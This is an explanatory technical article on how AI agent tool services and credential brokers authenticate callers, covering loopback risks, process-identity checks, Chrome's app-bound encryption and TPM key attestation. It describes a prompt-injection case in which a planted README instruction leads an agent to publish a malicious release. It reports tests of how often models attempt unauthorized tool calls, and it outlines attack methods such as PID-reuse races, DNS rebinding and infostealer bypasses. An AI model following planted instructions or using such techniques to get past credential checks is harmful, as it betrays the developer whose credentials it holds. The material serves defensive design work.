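# Authenticating Callers to AI Agent Tooling: Device Enrollment, Short-Lived Tokens and Hardware-Backed Keys

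## Agents, tool services and the question of who is calling

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions such as editing a file, sending a message or publishing software. The model relies on other programs to carry out these actions, and many of those programs hold passwords, keys or tokens for outside services. Caller authentication is how such a program establishes which process, device or agent sent a request before answering it.

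Operating systems, databases and cloud platforms needed ways to tell one calling program from another long before AI agents existed. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for giving agents their own keys, lists what agents add to the problem: they read text from strangers as they work, they start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not observe, and they act at machine speed with no person checking each step. In practice, they also inherit whatever credentials are already on the developer's machine.

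Here, "agent" means the model-driven process and every subprocess it starts. The agent runtime is the ordinary software that launches the model-driven process, passes on its requests and owns its network connections. A tool service is a program that carries out actions for the agent, such as running commands or calling an outside API. A credential broker holds secrets or keys, and uses them or issues tokens when other programs request it. Runtimes and tool services commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose servers can be local processes or remote services.

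### A developer's laptop

For example, a developer might maintain a JavaScript package on npm, the public package registry that GitHub runs, and work with a coding agent on a laptop. The agent's runtime runs shell commands as subprocesses and passes other requests to a local tool service that prepares and publishes releases. The tool service listens on loopback (localhost), the network address that programs on one machine use to reach each other. It stores no npm credentials. When it needs one, it requests one from a credential broker, a separate background program that can obtain a publishing token for the package. All of these programs run under the developer's own user account, as desktop software normally does.

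The project depends on other people's packages, and one of them has an install script, a program that npm runs while installing the package. Suppose a new version carries a hostile script, and the agent runs `npm install` during an ordinary task. The script then starts as a subprocess of the agent, with the developer's privileges. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, npm does not run install scripts in dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. The attack therefore works only if npm is older or the developer has approved the script. Approval is an ordinary step for packages that compile native code during installation, because npm now blocks those builds too.

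The main target for a thief is the publishing token. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) capped the lifetime of tokens with write permission at 90 days. New ones require two-factor authentication by default, so a person must supply a second proof of identity. Developers can switch on a bypass for automated jobs, and a broker that serves an agent unattended would need it. A thief with a leaked bypass token could once take over the account by creating more tokens or adding a maintainer. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) blocked this in July. As of December 2026, a bypass token can still publish a release directly.

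### One tool call, step by step

The developer asks the agent to release a new version of the package.

1. The runtime sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model's output contains a structured request: the name of a tool and a set of arguments, here the package and version number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own."
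2. The runtime forwards the request to the tool service over loopback. The tool service must decide whether the connection comes from the runtime or from some other program on the laptop. The install script can open the same connection.
3. The tool service asks the credential broker for a publishing token. The broker must decide whether the process asking is the tool service, and perhaps also which agent and which user the tool service is working for.
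4. The tool service uploads the release to npm and presents the token. The registry must decide whose upload this is, and the token is all it has to go on.
5. The registry's reply travels back through the tool service and the runtime into the conversation, where it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request.

Step 4 was the least settled of these when *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, surveyed the field. MCP had not fully standardized how a tool service authenticates to an outside platform on an agent's behalf, and developers often devised their own methods.

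Web encryption does not establish who is calling at step 4 either. In the usual encrypted connection, the client checks the server's identity, so the tool service can be confident that it has reached npm, but the connection does not require the server to check the client's identity. On loopback, often neither side checks the other, so a program that took the tool service's port first could pose as the tool service and collect the runtime's requests.

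### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling. NIST's *Glossary*, which accompanies the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, defines it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator (such as a password or a device that holds a key) tied to an account. Authorization is the decision to grant the caller the access it asks for, which software typically makes by evaluating the caller's attributes.

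Authorization depends on authentication. To decide whether an agent may perform an action for a person, a service needs what South calls a verifiable "who", and when an agent acts on someone's behalf, the service must verify both the agent and the user. The agent software has to show that it is the client it claims to be, and the user has to show both their identity and their intention to delegate.

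On the laptop, authentication fails if the install script obtains a token by posing as the tool service. Authorization fails if the broker correctly recognizes the tool service but gives it a token for every package the developer owns when the task concerned only one. Stronger proof of identity would not prevent this second failure. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review the common credential types with this distinction in mind. For instance, an identity issued to a running program shows the service which runtime is calling, but not which user or task it is calling for.

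### Bearer secrets and private keys

A caller can authenticate by showing a secret or by proving that it holds one. The npm token is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for presenting such tokens to web services, specifies that any party in possession of a bearer token can use it without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. The caller has to send the token to use it, so every program that handles the request can read it. A copy also works from another machine, and the registry cannot tell it from the original.

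A private key is a secret that its owner never has to send. It is mathematically linked to a public key, which the owner gives out freely. A program can use the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A signature alone does not prove that the signer is there now, because an eavesdropper can record it and send it again. NIST notes that digital signatures give no protection against such replay.

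Challenge-response supplies the missing freshness. The service sends the caller a nonce *n*, a value it has never used before with that key. The caller returns *s* = Sign(private key, *n*), and the service accepts only if Verify(public key, *n*, *s*) succeeds. A recorded response fails because it signs an earlier *n*. The private key never crosses the connection.

This proves only that a program able to use the private key answered this challenge just now. The install script can copy a key stored in an ordinary file as easily as it can copy a token. If the key is in a chip that will not release it, the script can still try to get the chip to sign, and as Ganesan points out, most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature.

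### Five attackers

How much any proof is worth depends on what the attacker already controls.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Position on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or web attacker | Servers, web pages, network traffic | Runs no program on the machine, but may reach loopback services through a page open in the browser |
| Author of planted text | An issue, README, web page or tool result that the agent reads | Has no code and no credentials there; influences what the model outputs |
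| Same-user code | A program running under the developer's account | The install script: can read the developer's files and connect to local services |
| Host administrator | Root, administrator or kernel privileges | Can read other programs' memory and falsify what the operating system reports |
| Someone with physical access | The machine itself | Can remove the disk, start another operating system or probe the chips |

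Published threat models for agents tend to leave out the last two attackers. Ganesan considers attackers like the first three, along with a tampered cloud image, but puts administrators and physical attacks out of scope. Surapani and colleagues exclude hardware compromise except where it directly affects authorization at run time. These limits are fair for a design paper, but a comparison of methods has to include both attackers, since engineers developed secure hardware and remote attestation (a signed report of what a machine is running) largely for cases where an attacker controls the operating system or holds the device.

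Each row describes where an attacker starts, and attackers can move from one row to another. If text in a README leads the agent to download and run a program, whoever wrote the text now has code running on the laptop as the same user. A flaw in the operating system can then give that code administrator rights.

### The confused deputy

Someone who plants text doesn't need to impersonate anyone, because of a much older problem that Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

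Hardy's "nearly true story" comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX, along with a file of usage statistics and the company's billing file. The staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory so that it could record its statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

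The operating system had correctly identified the compiler, and the compiler did have permission. In Hardy's account, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. Checking file names was impractical because users had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories, and every new sensitive file would have needed a new rule. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

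Work on agents has adapted the idea in more than one way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) takes a set **R** of permitted pairs of subject and resource, and identifies a confused deputy when an agent accesses a target for a user where (user, target) ∉ **R** but (agent, target) ∈ **R**, as when an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. That condition does not fit the laptop case, because the developer is allowed to publish and the person who lacks permission is whoever wrote the planted text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a definition that covers this case, in which injected content steers an agent that holds legitimate authority: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

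Language models are unusually open to attacks by planted text, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. For that reason David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". David C doubts that models can be repaired as Hardy's compiler could, and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

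The software around the model often adds no authorization check of its own. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools a model could call, but by default none checked whether the operator had authorized the values in a particular call. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain's default code carried out a scripted model request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. The same request failed when a separate program checked the account against an approved list that the model could not alter.

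Models vary a good deal in how often they produce such requests. Mellafe Zuvic reports sandbox tests of 27 models, with planted instructions worded to look like part of the user's task. The average rate of unauthorized attempts was 0.603 for the twelve cheaper models and 0.189 for the fifteen flagship models, and both groups had high outliers.

An attacker could plant an instruction in a README on the laptop, saying that the next release must include an extra file, which is malicious. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs an ordinary publishing request, the genuine runtime forwards it to the genuine tool service, and the broker issues a token to the program that should have one. Every authentication check succeeds. The tool service is also poorly placed to notice anything odd, because under the Model Context Protocol the full conversation stays with the host application, and servers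 receive only the context they need.

At this point, only authorization can provide protection, either by limiting what a release may contain or by having a person review it first. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. npm plans to require human approval for releases that rely on bypass tokens. GitHub is aiming to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027, after which they will only be able to stage a release for a maintainer to approve with two-factor authentication.

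## Asking the operating system which process is calling (from the 1980s)

The tool service on the developer's laptop has accepted a connection and must check whether the runtime opened it. A shared secret would be weak evidence, since the install script could usually read it too. On some kinds of local connection, the service can instead ask the operating system's kernel which process is at the other end. The kernel is the privileged core that starts processes, keeps track of them and carries data between them.

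### What the kernel reports

Berkeley Unix introduced the Unix socket in 1983. It works like a network connection, except that both ends are on one machine and clients usually find it under a file name. On Linux, the permissions on that file limit which accounts can connect. Windows programs use named pipes for the same kind of local connection. A service on either system can ask the kernel for peer credentials, a few facts about the process at the other end.

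| Connection | Call or option | What the service gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unix socket on Linux | `SO_PEERCRED` | Process number, user and group |
| Unix socket on BSD and macOS | `getpeereid` | Effective user and group, no process number |
| Unix socket on macOS | `LOCAL_PEERPID` | Process number |
| Named pipe on Windows | `GetNamedPipeClientProcessId` | Process number |

A Windows service can also identify the user by briefly impersonating the client (taking on its security identity) and reading the account from that identity.

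Callers cannot simply make up their user and group. According to the Arch Linux manual page *getpeereid(3bsd)*, a process can influence what its peer sees only by connecting or listening under different credentials, and an ordinary program cannot switch to someone else's account. The process number on a Windows pipe is weaker evidence. James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero showed in 2019 that a client can make the pipe report a different number.

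Peer credentials therefore work well for telling one account from another. SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running programs, starts from this kind of kernel data. On the laptop, though, every caller has the same user and group, and only the process number differs.

That number can also be out of date. Linux fixes the credentials when a process connects, according to the manual text in pkg.go.dev's *peercred* (2025). Child processes inherit open connections unless the parent marks them for closing, so if the runtime connects to the broker and then starts a shell, the shell may be able to write to the same connection while the broker still sees the runtime's number. On macOS, according to the documentation for the Python library unix-cred, the number can change during a connection because it belongs to whichever process last accessed the socket. A Linux service can instead request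 credentials with each message. By default these are the sender's process number and its real user and group, as manpath.be's *UNIX(7)* explains, and the kernel does not let an ordinary sender claim another process's number.

Some Linux systems also run SELinux, which attaches a security label to every process. A service can read its peer's label through the socket option described in *SO_PEERSEC(2const)*. Labels can distinguish two programs running under one account if someone has written a policy that gives them different labels. But desktop distributions mostly give everything a user starts the same unconfined label.

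### Reused process numbers

A process number identifies a process only while that process exists. Afterwards, the kernel can give the number to a new process. Linux traditionally returned to low numbers after 32,768. On 64-bit systems the limit can be about four million, so reuse takes longer but is still possible.

Suppose the broker wants to serve only the tool service, and looks up the program file behind each process number. The check can go wrong as follows:

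1. The install script connects to the broker as process 4120 and asks for a publishing token.
2. The kernel correctly reports the number 4120 to the broker.
3. Before the broker looks up the number, the script exits, leaving the connection open in a child process.
4. A genuine copy of the tool service starts, and the kernel happens to give it the number 4120.
5. The broker looks up process 4120 and finds the tool service. It sends the token down the connection, where the script's child reads it.

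The broker needs a handle that refers to the process itself. Linux has had such handles, called pidfds, since 2019, and since version 6.5 in 2023 a service can get one directly for the process that connected to its Unix socket. A pidfd always refers to the same process, so the broker can look up the program by process number and then use the pidfd to confirm that the caller is still running. If it is, no other process can have held that number during the lookup. An open process handle on Windows gives similar protection, because Windows does not reassign the number while the handle is open.

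A pidfd does not help if the caller changes its program. On Unix systems, a process can replace the program it is running, an operation called exec, and keep its process number. A hostile program could send its request and then exec the genuine tool service before the broker checked what the process was running. The pidfd would remain valid because the process is still the same.

macOS covers this case with the audit token, a record that the kernel attaches to messages between programs. Besides the user and the process number, the token contains a version number that changes when a process starts and again whenever it executes a new program. If a service looks up the caller's code signature by audit token, the lookup fails when the sender has since become something else. For years, however, Apple's main programming interface for such services gave developers a documented way to get the process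 number and none to get the token, and many services checked signatures by number as a result.

### ssh-agent and the account as the unit of trust

The SSH remote-login software has included a credential broker called ssh-agent (unrelated to AI agents) since the 1990s. It keeps the user's private keys in memory and signs login challenges for programs that connect over a Unix socket, without giving them the keys. The user has to type a passphrase only once. OpenSSH's version checks which user each connecting program is running as, and accepts only root and the account that started ssh-agent.

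Any program running under that account can therefore obtain signatures. The install script on the laptop can have ssh-agent sign a login to the developer's servers for as long as the key stays loaded, although it cannot read the key through the socket. Trusting every program under an account made more sense when the account's owner had chosen most of them, before one `npm install` could bring in hundreds of packages written by strangers.

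OpenSSH users can limit the damage by requiring a confirmation dialog for each signature or, since version 8.9 in 2022, by restricting a key to particular destinations. Neither measure identifies the requesting program to ssh-agent.

### Code signatures, file paths and ancestry

Once a service has reliably identified the calling process, it can check which program that process is running. On macOS the usual evidence is the code signature, a publisher's signature over the program file that the system can check while the program runs. Services that use XPC, Apple's mechanism for messages between programs, can specify a signing requirement, such as a particular developer and program identifier, and since macOS 12 the system can enforce it for them. The Keychain, which stores passwords and keys, also uses signatures. Its traditional access lists name the applications that may read an item, and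 macOS prompts the user before letting any other program read it.

These checks work best for self-contained applications. Many tool services are JavaScript or Python programs, and the kernel identifies their processes as Node or Python because the script is just a file that the interpreter reads. On the laptop, the tool service and the install script could both run in the same copy of Node, with the same file path and the same valid signature from Node's publisher. If the developer once clicked "Always Allow" for Node in a Keychain dialog, that permission also covers the install script. A service can look for the script's name in the process's command line, but the process can rewrite that text.

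Developers can partly avoid this problem by packaging a script and its interpreter as one signed program, so that the signature covers both, but any process under the account can still start that program. If the program is a command-line client that prints a token, the install script can run it and read the output. The broker has then identified its client correctly, but the client is acting for the wrong party, much as Hardy's compiler did. Apple's `security` command has this weakness. When a script uses it to save a password, the Keychain by default lists the command as the trusted application, so other scripts can run the same command to read the password.

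A signature also describes the program file, not the running process, which an attacker may be able to change. Debuggers can read and alter another program's memory, and environment variables can make some programs load extra code as they start. The macOS hardened runtime blocks much of this for applications that adopt it. On many Linux systems, a setting prevents ordinary processes from debugging anything except their descendants.

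Ancestry is a third kind of evidence. Each process has a parent, so a broker can follow the chain upwards and check whether the agent runtime is in it. This excludes unrelated malware that the developer started from a download folder, but not the install script, which descends from the runtime through a shell and npm. The records are also imperfect. On Unix, a process gets a new parent when its original parent exits, and on Windows, a program can name another process as the parent of one it starts. Ganesan, whose proposed design uses an ancestry check, describes the check as a software control that an administrator can defeat.

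The checks are stronger together. A broker could accept calls only from a signed, self-contained tool service that the runtime itself started, which would stop the install script from calling the broker directly. The script could still send its request to the tool service, which would pass it on, so strict checks at the broker add little protection unless the tool service also checks its callers.

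One solution, though somewhat less convenient, is to run the agent's subprocesses under their own account or in a virtual machine. The install script then no longer runs as the same user as the broker, so the simplest peer-credential check can distinguish them. The broker also needs other protection from the agent's account, for instance by keeping the broker's program and configuration files where that account cannot write.

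### Loopback connections and web pages

Many tool services listen on a loopback port because web libraries make this easy and the same code works over a network, but they lose access to peer credentials. A service that accepts a loopback connection gets the address 127.0.0.1 and a port number, which don't by themselves identify the calling program. Programs under other accounts can connect too, since a port has no file permissions. The service could search the operating system's table of open connections for the calling process, but this lookup happens after the connection is made and is subject to the race described above. A connection from 127.0.0.1 can also carry a remote caller's request if a proxy on the machine forwards traffic from the internet.

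A web page can also act as a local caller, because the browser that runs its scripts is a local program. A page on any site can make the browser send a request to a port on the visitor's machine. The browser's same-origin policy, which keeps sites apart, normally stops the page from reading the reply. It does not block every request, however, and a request may trigger an action in the service even if the page cannot read the reply. The policy does not cover WebSockets, which are connections that carry messages in both directions, so a service that accepts them has to do its own checking.

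DNS rebinding removes the restriction on reading. DNS translates names such as `example.com` into network addresses, and whoever owns a name decides what it translates to.

1. The developer opens a page on a site the attacker owns. The browser looks up the site's name, gets the address of the attacker's server and loads the page.
2. The attacker changes the address for that name to 127.0.0.1.
3. The page sends another request to its own site. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the developer's laptop.
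4. As the name has not changed, the browser treats the reply as coming from the page's own site and lets the page read it.

The browser's requests include a Host header with the hostname from the URL, so after rebinding the local service receives the attacker's domain name instead of `localhost`. Many requests also include an Origin header with the site that the page came from. A service that rejects unknown values in either header stops rebinding and most direct requests from other sites, because the page cannot change these headers. A program outside the browser can set both, so the install script passes the checks by sending the expected values.

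The MCP Inspector, the Model Context Protocol project's tool for testing MCP servers, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-49596), with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The Inspector has a web interface and a local proxy that starts the server under test, so requests to the proxy can contain a command to run. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate the senders of these requests. Researchers at the security firm Oligo found that a malicious web page could run code on the developer's machine by sending the proxy a command. The June 2025 fix added a session token and a check on where requests came from.

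The unfixed Inspector would have been of little use to the install script, which could already run commands as the developer. The web page gained far more, because it had no foothold on the laptop and the Inspector let it run commands as the developer too. A credential broker on loopback is valuable to both attackers because it gives access to credentials that neither has. Researchers have also taken over OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, through its loopback port.

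Browsers have begun to restrict websites' access to programs on the user's machine. *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) announced a Local Network Access permission, which Chrome requests when a public site uses `fetch()` to reach the local network, defined to include the user's own machine. It became the default in Chrome 142. The stated aim was to protect routers and other private devices from forged requests and to make it harder for sites to profile a user's network. The person using the browser decides whether to grant the permission, and it has no effect on programs outside the browser.

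### Chrome's app-bound encryption

The largest public test of caller checks on one machine began in July 2024, when Google (2024) introduced app-bound encryption in Chrome 127 for Windows. Google designed it to protect against infostealers, malware that copies credentials from a computer and sends them to an attacker. Attackers especially want session cookies, the bearer tokens that keep a user logged in to a website. Chrome had been protecting its cookies with Windows' Data Protection API (DPAPI), which decrypts data for any program running as the same user, including an infostealer.

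Google wanted Windows to decrypt the cookies for Chrome alone. Novick (2025), in *C4 Bomb*, a study for the security company CyberArk, sets out how the design works:

1. Chrome creates a key for its cookies and sends it to the elevation service, a small Google program that runs as SYSTEM, the highly privileged account that Windows uses for its own services.
2. The service notes the file path of the calling program and encrypts the path and the key together, first with the user's DPAPI and then with SYSTEM's. Chrome stores the result in an ordinary file.
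3. When Chrome next needs the key, it sends the encrypted data back. The service removes both layers and compares the stored path with the path of the program now calling.
4. If they match, the service returns the key.

Chromium (2024), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, identifies the caller by getting a process handle directly from the Windows system that delivered the request, so it does not have to look up a process number afterwards. Its comparison is then less specific than the name "app-bound" suggests. The check in Chromium (2022) removes the file name from the caller's path, along with a final folder name such as "Application" or a version number, so any program in Chrome's folder would pass. The check does not look at code signatures.

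That is safe only if attackers cannot write to the folder. Chromium's documentation says the path check is for programs installed in a trusted location such as `C:\Program Files`, where an ordinary user cannot add files. It warns that elsewhere an attacker could easily bypass the check by putting a file in the right place. Developer software such as command-line tools and npm packages often sits in folders that belong to the user, so a broker that recognized it by path would accept whatever the install script had put there.

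Google acknowledged that malware could still get past the design by gaining system privileges or injecting code into Chrome, but argued that both would look suspicious to antivirus software. It expected the design to help most in companies that do not let employees run downloads as administrator.

Novick credits the new encryption with disrupting the infostealer trade, but the first bypasses came within months. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that the developers of Meduza, Whitesnake, Lumma and Lumar advertised ways around it, and that researchers confirmed at least some of their claims. In October 2024 Alex Hagenah published a tool that used much the same methods. The security company Elastic examined several infostealer families and found them reading the browser's memory, using Chrome's remote debugging feature, and getting Chrome's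 own services to decrypt the key.

Novick looked for attacks that needed neither administrator rights nor access to Chrome's process, and found two. One relied on Chrome not authenticating the service. Windows lets a user's own settings override the machine-wide record of which program provides a service, so malware could direct Chrome to a fake service or to none. If Chrome found no service, it went back to the old encryption, which any program running under the user's account could undo. Chrome lost the cookies it had saved before the malware changed the setting, so the malware had to wait for new ones.

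The other attack was possible because the caller's expected path was inside the encrypted data, so the service had to decrypt the data before it could check who was calling. Any program could therefore make it attempt a decryption with SYSTEM's authority. Windows recorded different errors in its event log depending on how an attempt failed, and Novick could work out the contents by sending many slightly altered copies and reading the errors. This is called a padding oracle attack, after the filler bytes whose validity the errors reveal. It took about 16 hours. With some limits, it also worked on secrets that SYSTEM had encrypted for other purposes, such as passwords saved for scheduled tasks. Ordinary programs had no way to attack these secrets before Google added the service to protect Chrome's cookies.

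Microsoft declined to treat the second attack as a security flaw it needed to fix, saying it was hard to exploit in practice. Google fixed it in Chrome in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bawa. In the same period, Google began encrypting data in a way that ties it to the running process, to make Chrome's memory harder to read.

Novick had considered faking Chrome's path and judged it difficult, because the path appears to come from the kernel. So the kernel's identification of the caller proved fairly reliable. Attackers instead targeted the link between Chrome and the service, the decryption step, and above all Chrome itself, which has to hold the key in readable form to use it.

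VoidStealer, which drew attention in March 2026, does that. According to Kaspersky, it attaches to Chrome as a debugger, pauses it at the moment of decryption and copies the key from memory. The service has already given the key to the real Chrome by then, so a better caller check would not have prevented the theft. Elastic's *REVSTEALER ramps up* describes another infostealer that starts the browser under a debugger for the same purpose. An attacker may not need the key at all. The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers* describes a way to turn on the debugging interface in a browser that is already running, which lets an intruder with code on the machine use the browser's logged-in sessions directly.

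Google has continued to harden Chrome against other local programs. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports a first version of "process isolation", which stops some kinds of local malware from interacting with the browser, though users then had to turn it on through an experimental setting. But infostealers have also adapted. *Warden Stealer* (Krejsa and Rubín, 2026) reports that the infostealer of that name, on sale since August 2026, includes a bypass for app-bound encryption and within a few months had become one of the most common infostealers among customers of the security company Gen. In September its developers announced that it would also collect tokens from AI coding agents. The local files of tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor can contain access tokens and the credentials in MCP configurations. If these are stored in plain files, a thief can read them without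 passing any caller check.

By April 2026 Google had concluded that "there is no reliable way to prevent cookie exfiltration using software alone", because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep their cookies (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). Google responded with Device Bound Session Credentials. On websites that support this system, Chrome gets new short-lived cookies only by proving that it can use a private key in the computer's secure hardware. Malware can still copy a cookie from a protected session, but the copy soon expires, and the thief cannot renew it without the key. The system became generally available on Windows with Chrome 146, and *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported its extension to macOS in August.

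## Private keys held in secure hardware (from the 2000s)

Device Bound Session Credentials build on the much older idea of keeping a private key in hardware that signs with it but never releases it. Such hardware, a chip or isolated processor, was already common in smart cards when computer makers began putting Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) into PCs in the 2000s. Windows 11 requires the current version, TPM 2.0. The credential broker on the developer's laptop could use a TPM key to authenticate itself to an outside service, and the install script could not copy that key the way it can copy a token.

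### How the hardware creates and uses a key

With a TPM, the process works like this:

1. A program requests a new key pair and specifies its properties, such as whether the key may ever move to another TPM and what a caller must present to use it.
2. The TPM generates the pair internally. It has little storage, so it encrypts the private key under another key that never leaves the TPM, and returns the encrypted copy along with the public key. The program keeps both in an ordinary file.
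3. To get a signature, the program loads the file into the TPM, presents a PIN or whatever else the properties require, and sends a hash of the message. The TPM decrypts the private key internally and returns the signature.

The install script may be able to read the file, but only this TPM can decrypt it. If the key's properties fix it to this TPM, no command will return the private key in readable form or re-encrypt it for another TPM, a guarantee that movable keys lack.

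The Secure Enclave, an isolated processor inside Apple's chips, also gives programs an encrypted copy of the key to store. On Android, StrongBox keeps keys in a separate tamper-resistant chip. A FIDO security key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects by short-range radio. It uses a different key pair for each website and follows the standards of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (key pairs that replace passwords).

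| Hardware | Isolation | Conditions a key can carry | User-presence check | Evidence for a remote party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 | Separate chip, or firmware in an isolated part of the processor | PIN or password, state of the system, combinations of these | None by default | Attestation that leads back to the manufacturer's certificate |
| Secure Enclave | Isolated processor within Apple's chip | Passcode, fingerprint or face | Optional for each key | Apple's App Attest service |
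| StrongBox | Separate chip | Screen lock or biometrics | Optional for each key | Certificate chain that describes the key and its protection |
| FIDO security key | Separate device | One website per key, PIN or fingerprint | Touch | Attestation at registration, of varying strength |

Isolation varies even within one row. A discrete TPM is a separate chip, and *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) points out that it communicates with the processor over an exposed connection that someone holding the computer can tap. Firmware TPMs, which are now more common, hide this traffic by running inside the processor, but they have to store their data on an ordinary flash chip elsewhere on the circuit board.

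Android apps get StrongBox only if they ask for it. The default is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which *KeyDroid* (2025) describes as a logically isolated area of the main processor. The TEE keeps keys away from the Android system but is still open to some physical attacks. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (Oberhansl, Schink and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why apps don't use StrongBox more. StrongBox is much slower, and on a Pixel 8 it supported only one elliptic curve for signatures. Only five of the twelve phones in a public security database that were released after January 2022 had StrongBox.

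The evidence from FIDO devices varies too. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Key Attestation* (2015) lets a device sign its attestation with the new key, an option typically used by devices that cannot protect a separate attestation key. This signature shows that the device can use the private key, but not where the key is stored.

### TPM key attestation

A public key looks the same whether its private half is in a chip or in a file. A company that wants its server to accept the broker's key only when a TPM holds the private half therefore needs evidence from the TPM. The evidence starts with the endorsement key, which the manufacturer puts into each TPM along with a certificate for the key's public half.

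The endorsement key usually cannot sign because, as Parsec's *Key Attestation Parameters* notes, the endorsement keys that manufacturers certify are overwhelmingly decryption keys. One reason to limit their use is privacy, since a permanent key that signed for every service would let those services track the computer. The TPM therefore creates a second key, the attestation key, which signs statements about the TPM and its other keys. The server must use a procedure called credential activation to check that both keys are in the same TPM.

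1. The laptop sends the server the endorsement key's certificate, the attestation key's public half and a description of the attestation key's properties.
2. The server checks the certificate. Microsoft's *Processing Rules for Key Attestation Based on Certificates* requires that it contain the right public key and chain up to a root the server trusts, and that the server check for revocation where the certificate makes this possible.
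3. The server computes Name(AK), a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties. It picks a random seed and a random secret *c*, and derives an encryption key *K* = KDF(seed, Name(AK)), where KDF is a standard function for deriving keys.
4. It encrypts *c* with *K*, encrypts the seed with the public endorsement key, and sends both to the laptop.
5. The laptop passes them to the TPM and indicates which two keys to use. The TPM decrypts the seed with its endorsement key, computes the Name of the attestation key it has loaded, and derives *K*. If the key or any of its properties differ from what the laptop told the server, the Name differs too, and the TPM returns an error instead of *c*.
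6. The laptop sends *c* back. The server can now trust the attestation key.
7. The laptop creates the key that the broker will use. The TPM signs a statement containing that key's Name with the attestation key, and includes a fresh nonce from the server. The server checks the statement and registers the new key or issues a certificate for it.

According to Google's *Credential Activation*, once activation is complete, the server can be sure of the attestation key's properties and which device it belongs to. The certification in step 7 extends this assurance to the new key. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* concludes that any use of the private key must have taken place inside that TPM, which is what matters for authentication.

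The server has therefore verified that a TPM from a manufacturer it trusts holds the new key and that the key cannot leave that TPM. It has also verified what a caller must present to use the key. A later signature over a fresh nonce proves that this TPM signed after the server chose the nonce.

This evidence does not identify the calling process. The TPM receives commands from the operating system and checks whether they satisfy the key's policy, for instance by including the right PIN. Any program that meets the policy can use the key, and if the policy sets no conditions, any program that can send the TPM a command can use it. The certificate also identifies a TPM rather than a laptop, so the company needs a record of which TPM belongs to which machine. A program on one machine can still forward the server's challenges to a TPM in another. A TPM can report what software a machine started,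 but only in a separate signed statement called a quote.

Phone attestations also give some information about the caller. An Android attestation includes the name and signing certificate of the app that owns the key, and App Attest covers the app's identifier. The phone's operating system supplies this information, so it is only as reliable as that system.

### Forged attestations in 2026

All of this depends on the TPM's code. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, disclosed two flaws in the reference code that many manufacturers build on. Each flaw let an attacker obtain a certificate for a key that was not in the TPM.

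The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes the first, CVE-2026-6726. The code reused memory slots without erasing them. An attacker could load the description of an outside key, remove it, start a hash calculation in the same slot and then run credential activation on that slot. The TPM used the Name left over from the outside key, so the attacker passed the server's challenge.

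The other flaw was in RSA decryption. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the time the TPM took to reject badly formed data leaked information about the decrypted contents. An attacker could create an attestation key, keep its private half, and decrypt the server's challenge for that key by sending the TPM many altered copies of the encrypted challenge and timing its responses.

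Both attacks need elevated privileges on the machine, so the install script would first have to gain administrator rights to use them. But attestation matters most against a host administrator, because an administrator can already falsify whatever the operating system reports. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected.

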